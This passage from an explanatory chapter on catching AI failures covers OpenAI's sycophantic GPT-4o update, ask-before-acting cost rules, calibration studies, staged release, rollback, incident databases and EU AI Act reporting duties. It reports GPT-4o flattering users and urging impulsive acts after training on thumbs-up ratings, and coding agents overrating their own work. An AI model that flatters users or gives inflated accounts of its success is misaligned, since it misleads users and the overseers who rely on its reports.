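Tests can also miss a behaviour because nobody has made it a criterion for release. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it markedly more sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April the company had noticed a problem. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million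 people were using ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI's postmortem *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces an update's sycophancy to its training. During reinforcement learning, a model writes answers and becomes more likely to produce the kinds that receive high scores. The update added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes the new score weakened the influence of the main one, which had limited sycophancy. Other changes, including changes to memory and the use of fresher data, may have contributed. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone.

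The update went through several kinds of check before release.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated evaluations of ability and behaviour | Generally good |
| A/B test, in which a small group of users tried the new version | The users seemed to like it |
| Conversations with expert testers | Some testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off |
| Release test for sycophancy | OpenAI had none |

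OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, its published rules for the model discouraged it, and its researchers were studying related problems. But the company had no test for sycophancy that could stop a release. It also hadn't asked its expert testers to look for sycophancy, and some of them were more concerned about changes in tone and style.

A larger A/B test would not have solved the problem with OpenAI's GPT-4o update. OpenAI's A/B tests use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among other measures, so the company judged the update partly by the same signal it had used to train it. If flattery earns approval, a larger test measures that approval more precisely and makes the release look safer. In its first statement, which the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A user may enjoy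 being told that a bad plan is brilliant and regret it a month later, after a short test has ended.

OpenAI therefore had to choose between good figures and the unease of a few experts. It released the update, a decision it now describes as "the wrong call". The decision is easier to criticise in hindsight, since experienced testers probably have vague doubts about many updates that turn out well, and the postmortem doesn't give the number of such false alarms. OpenAI has since promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour problems block a release even when the figures look good. It also acknowledges that far more people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier, and that this use had not been a main focus of its safety work.

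## Catching and limiting failures after release

Testing before release misses some faults, so companies also need ways to limit the harm those faults do. A system can check with the user before acting on a command it may have misunderstood. To limit the damage from bugs, a company can introduce changes gradually, monitor the live service and restore the previous version if a bug appears.

### When to ask before acting

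A system that acts immediately does no harm if it has understood the command. If it hasn't, the user suffers a loss, L. If c is the system's confidence that it has understood, the average loss from acting is (1 − c) × L. Asking always costs k, which covers the user's time and patience. The system should therefore ask when

(1 − c) × L > k

L and k can be in any unit, as long as both use the same one. The table assumes a penalty of 1 for each question and a system that is 97% confident.

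| Command | L | (1 − c) × L | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set a kitchen timer | 5 | 0.15 | Act |
| Send a recording to a contact | 100 | 3 | Ask |
| Delete files that have no backup | 10,000 | 300 | Ask |

The choice changes at a loss of about 33. By the same rule, a system needs a confidence of 1 − k/L before it acts, which is 80% for the timer, 99% for the recording and 99.99% for the files. Hardly any system that interprets language could justify 99.99% confidence, so an agent should nearly always ask before deleting something permanently.

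The rule assumes that a question always exposes the mistake. If it exposes the mistake only a fraction q of the time, the system should compare q × (1 − c) × L with k. In the Portland case, q was close to zero because nobody knew the Echo was listening. The value of k also varies, because the twentieth question of the day annoys people more than the first.

### Calibration

The rule works only if c is accurate. A system is well calibrated if it is right about 97% of the time when its confidence is 97%, about 60% of the time when its confidence is 60%, and so on. Suppose a system reports 97% but is right only 80% of the time, and a mistake causes a loss of 20. It calculates an average loss of 0.6 and acts, but the true average loss is 4, four times the loss from asking. An underconfident system asks too often.

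Speech recognisers can be reasonably well calibrated in good conditions. Huo, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition*, played 400 sentences to a medium-sized English version of Whisper at 29 levels of noise. They measured its confidence by the probability it gave each token it chose. Errors rose quickly once the noise was louder than the speech, but calibration held up until the noise was 5 to 10 decibels louder. Between those points, Whisper's confidence fell as its errors rose, so a system using the rule would have asked more often.

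Calibration broke down in heavier noise. In the noisiest recordings, 11.1% of all tokens were wrong even though Whisper's confidence in them was above 70%. Huo and colleagues trained a small additional network to find such tokens and lower their confidence without changing the transcript, which reduced the share to 6.6%. They had removed obvious hallucinations first, so these figures don't cover invented sentences. In *Adopting Whisper for Confidence Estimation*, Aggarwal, Nair and colleagues (2025) instead retrained Whisper itself to score each word of a transcript. Even the smallest version then did better than a conventional confidence estimator on eight unfamiliar collections of speech.

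Coding agents are much more overconfident. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 difficult programming tasks. A second copy of each model, which could read the code but not run the tests, estimated the chance of success at several stages.

| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate three-quarters of the way through | Average estimate after reviewing the finished work |
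|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 17% | 61% |

The agents' confidence usually fell as they worked, but it fell about as much on tasks they solved as on tasks they failed. It rose when the reviewing copy saw a finished solution, perhaps because finished code looks plausible. In one case, the reviewer gave a one-line change an 85% chance of being correct. A reviewer told to look for bugs noticed that another part of the program would still leave out the new information, and gave the change 25%. The change failed. Across all three models, telling reviewers to look for bugs reduced the share of failed tasks they rated at 70% or higher from 72% to 45%, but raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52.

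Besides being well calibrated, a system's estimates have to distinguish its good answers from its bad ones. For GPT-5.2-Codex, a simple statistical correction made the estimates match the success rate almost exactly. But a model that gives every task a 35% chance and solves 35% of them is also perfectly calibrated, and its estimates can't show which tasks need a person's attention. When Kaddour and colleagues compared a task that GPT-5.2-Codex had solved with one it had failed, the reviewer had given the solved task the higher estimate only 58% of the time, where guessing would achieve 50%.

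Newer models also overestimate their chances of success, to different degrees. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to predict their success on command-line tasks before starting. GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 and 15 percentage points on two sets of tasks, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38 and 41. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) found that training can help. Small models rewarded for confidence that matched their results learned to recognise earlier which tasks they would fail. The evidence comes mainly from two text-based environments, and a third test, on online shopping, was inconclusive.

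All these agent studies measure whether a model expects to finish a task. An agent can understand a request and still write faulty code, so its confidence that it has understood an instruction could be better or worse calibrated than its confidence that it will finish the task.

### Voice, screen and undo

A system can ask the user aloud or on a screen, or it can act at once and let the user reverse the action.

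| Safeguard | Main advantage | Cost | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken confirmation | Works while the user is driving or cooking | A few seconds each time | The reply goes through the same recogniser |
| Confirmation on a screen | Background talk can't tap a button | The user has to look and touch | People may tap "yes" out of habit |
| Undo | No interruption when the system is right | The developer has to make the action reversible | The user has to notice the mistake in time |

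A spoken question also can't reveal that the assistant has confused words that sound alike. If a user has contacts called Sean and Shawn, "Send it to Sean?" sounds the same whichever one the assistant has chosen, while a screen can show the spelling or a photograph. Users can easily mishear "Fifty minutes?" as "fifteen minutes?", although an assistant could say "five-zero" instead.

Undo reduces L, the average loss from a mistake. Suppose sending a message to the wrong person causes a loss of 100, but in 90% of cases the user notices and cancels it in time, which reduces the loss to 2. L is then 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 100 = 11.8. If the assistant is 97% confident, the average loss from acting is 0.03 × 11.8 ≈ 0.35. This is less than the loss from asking a question, so the assistant should send the message without asking. If users notice only 20% of the mistakes, L is 80.4 and the average loss from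 acting is 2.4, so the assistant should ask. An undo button would not have helped the Portland couple, because they learned about the message from the person who received it.

A short delay can make some irreversible actions reversible. An email program that holds each message for 30 seconds gives the sender time to cancel it. A recycle bin does the same for deleted files.

### Staged release

Asking the user can't catch a bug that neither the user nor the system knows about. *Reliable releases and rollbacks* (Hilton, 2017) explains that engineers at Google assume any new release may contain bugs, because some appear only in live use. In a staged release, a company therefore gives a change to a small share of its users first. Google's *Canarying Releases* describes this as a partial and time-limited deployment followed by an evaluation. Engineers compare the small group, called the canary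 after the birds that miners used to detect gas, with the rest of the service.

The navigation company Waze estimates that canary releases can prevent a quarter of its incidents, including most of those that affect users, according to *Canary analysis* by Davidovich and Chamley. One of the two writers works at Waze.

Suppose a service with ten million requests a day sends 1% of them to a new version, in what is called a canary release, and the new version has a fault that affects one request in 100,000. The canary will trigger the fault about once a day and, by the rule of three, has to run for three days to have a 95% chance of at least one failure. If the engineers need two days to notice the fault and reverse the change, there will be about two failures with the canary, compared with 200 in a full release.

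However, they may not notice. If one request in 1,000 fails for ordinary reasons, the canary has about 100 failures a day, and that number typically varies by about ten. One more failure won't stand out unless it looks unusual, like an English answer with Thai characters in it.

A fault with a rare trigger may not appear in the canary. A three-day trial in June won't show that a calendar program fails on 29 February. If a fault affects only 50 customers with an unusual setting, a random 1% of customers has about a 60% chance (0.99⁵⁰) of including none of them. Choosing the canary group to cover different languages, devices and settings helps, but only for differences the engineers think of. The engineers also have to measure the right thing. OpenAI tried its sycophantic GPT-4o update on a small group of users first, and those users' reactions made it look like an improvement.

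Staged release delays repairs as well as new features. Waymo took 12 days to install its school bus update across its fleet, and until then some cars still had the old fault. Staged release also concentrates the risk on the first group to receive an update. That is acceptable for a text editor, but pedestrians near the first robotaxis with new software haven't agreed to take part in a trial.

### Live evaluation and user reports

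A fault can also enter a service after a release has passed its canary stage, for example when engineers change how requests reach the servers. Continuous evaluation tests for such faults by regularly sending the live service tasks with known answers. Anthropic initially misrouted 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. If a fault spoiled the same share of answers, 1,000 test requests an hour would produce about eight bad answers an hour.

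Test requests have to take the same routes as real ones. Anthropic's routing tends to keep each user on the same server, so tests from a single account could all go to a healthy one. Continuous evaluation also uses computing power that could serve customers, and it misses any fault that its tasks don't trigger.

User reports can reveal faults that nobody thought to test for, and often only the user knows what the right result was. A log records that an assistant set a fifty-minute timer, but not that the cook wanted fifteen minutes. But most failures produce no report. Suppose a fault causes 100 failures a day, users notice half of them, and one in 50 of those users complains. The company receives one report a day. If it gets 2,000 other complaints, many of them unfounded, that report is easy to miss.

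### Rollback

Rolling back to the previous version is fast because engineers can remove a fault without first understanding it. Anthropic could reverse its sampling change for Sonnet 4 without reproducing the bug on that model.

Rollback requires an earlier version without the fault. Whisper's tendency to invent text came from its original training, so there was no fault-free version to restore. OpenAI also can't withdraw the copies other companies have downloaded. Rolling back ordinary software can fail because the old version may be unable to read data the new one saved.

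Rollback also can't reverse harm that has already happened, such as a recording sent to someone's phone, erased files or an injury. If an AI scribe puts a wrong drug in 500 patients' notes, restoring last week's software doesn't correct those notes, and doctors may prescribe from them. The company needs a record of which version wrote each note so that somebody can find and correct the wrong ones. Actions that nobody can reverse need protection beforehand, such as a question to the user, a backup or a limit on what the system can do. Replit's separation of development and production databases is one such limit.

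### What incident databases record and miss

Companies can learn from each other's failures if somebody makes them public. Collections such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor contain only what people have reported publicly or submitted voluntarily. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that most of this information is general. Such information can show trends, but developers hold the detailed records needed to find a cause.

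Many failures never reach a database. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes a funnel in which somebody has to recognise that AI caused the harm and then report it, and the losses compound at each stage. For example, if people notice half of 1,000 harmful failures, attribute a fifth of those to AI and report a tenth of the failures they attribute, only ten reach the database.

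The losses are also uneven. The framework contrasts a shocking answer from an American chatbot, which spreads on social media, with a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people from certain postcodes. People there may not have the money to sue, and the lender may replace the model before anyone identifies the pattern. Slow harms are hard to record. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, points out that growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produces a specific event to report. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) notes that the databases over-represent large, English-speaking companies.

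The number of entries also depends on a few volunteers. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that seven contributors had submitted more than 70% of the incidents in the AI Incident Database. If one of them stopped, the count could fall even if AI systems had not improved. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) warns that such data usually reflect how people report more than how often incidents occur. The databases are therefore good evidence that a kind of failure can happen, but they don't reliably show how common it is.

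### The EU's monitoring and reporting duties

Articles 72 and 73 of the European Union's AI Act require providers of high-risk AI systems, mainly the companies that develop them, to collect and report some of this information themselves. High-risk systems include safety components of some regulated products (Annex I) and systems for sensitive uses such as employment, education and law enforcement (Annex III). Ordinary voice assistants and coding agents are not on either list.

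Article 72 requires the provider to have a written plan for post-market monitoring, which means checking how a system performs after its release. Mondaq's *AESIA's Specialised Technical Guides To Support Compliance* summarises advice from Spain's AI regulator, which recommends continuous measurements, automatic alerts and regular tests of accuracy. These are similar to the live evaluations described above.

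Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents. The Act defines these as death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The time limits in the European Commission's *Article 73* start when the provider becomes aware of the incident.

| Incident | Latest time for the report |
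|---|---|
| Most serious incidents | 15 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement of EU law | 2 days |

The first report may be incomplete. The provider must then investigate and correct the problem, and the national authority has seven days to take appropriate measures. While investigating, the provider must inform the authorities before changing the system in a way that could hide the cause. A company that rolls back a faulty version should therefore keep a copy of it.

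A 2026 amendment, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), delayed only part of the Act. Articles 72 and 73 kept their original start date of 2 August 2026, but the amendment postponed the rules that define a high-risk system until 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and until 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I.

Sources differ on when these duties apply. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* treats both as applicable to some Annex I products since August 2026. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives the 2027 and 2028 dates for incident reporting in its *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*. The later dates are more realistic. *Omnibus VII* (2025), a European Commission presentation on the proposed amendment, explains that no system counts as high-risk until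 the definition applies, so duties elsewhere in the Act have no practical effect before then. The presentation uses a different article as its example, but the reasoning applies equally to these two duties.

Even then, the duties will have large gaps. A system on the market before the relevant date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. However, providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. AI in cars falls under separate vehicle law, so Article 73 would not require a report if a robotaxi passed a stopped school bus in Europe. For medical devices, the article requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights, because device law has its own system for reporting injuries.

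In September 2025, the Commission published draft guidance on reporting. In *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) object that the guidance assumes one system and one event per incident. They give the example of Germany's fuel market, where pricing algorithms reacted to each other and raised prices although no company had arranged it. A reporting duty based on single serious events also works poorly for many software faults. The bugs in Claude spoiled answers for many people, but few of those answers would have counted as a serious incident on their own.
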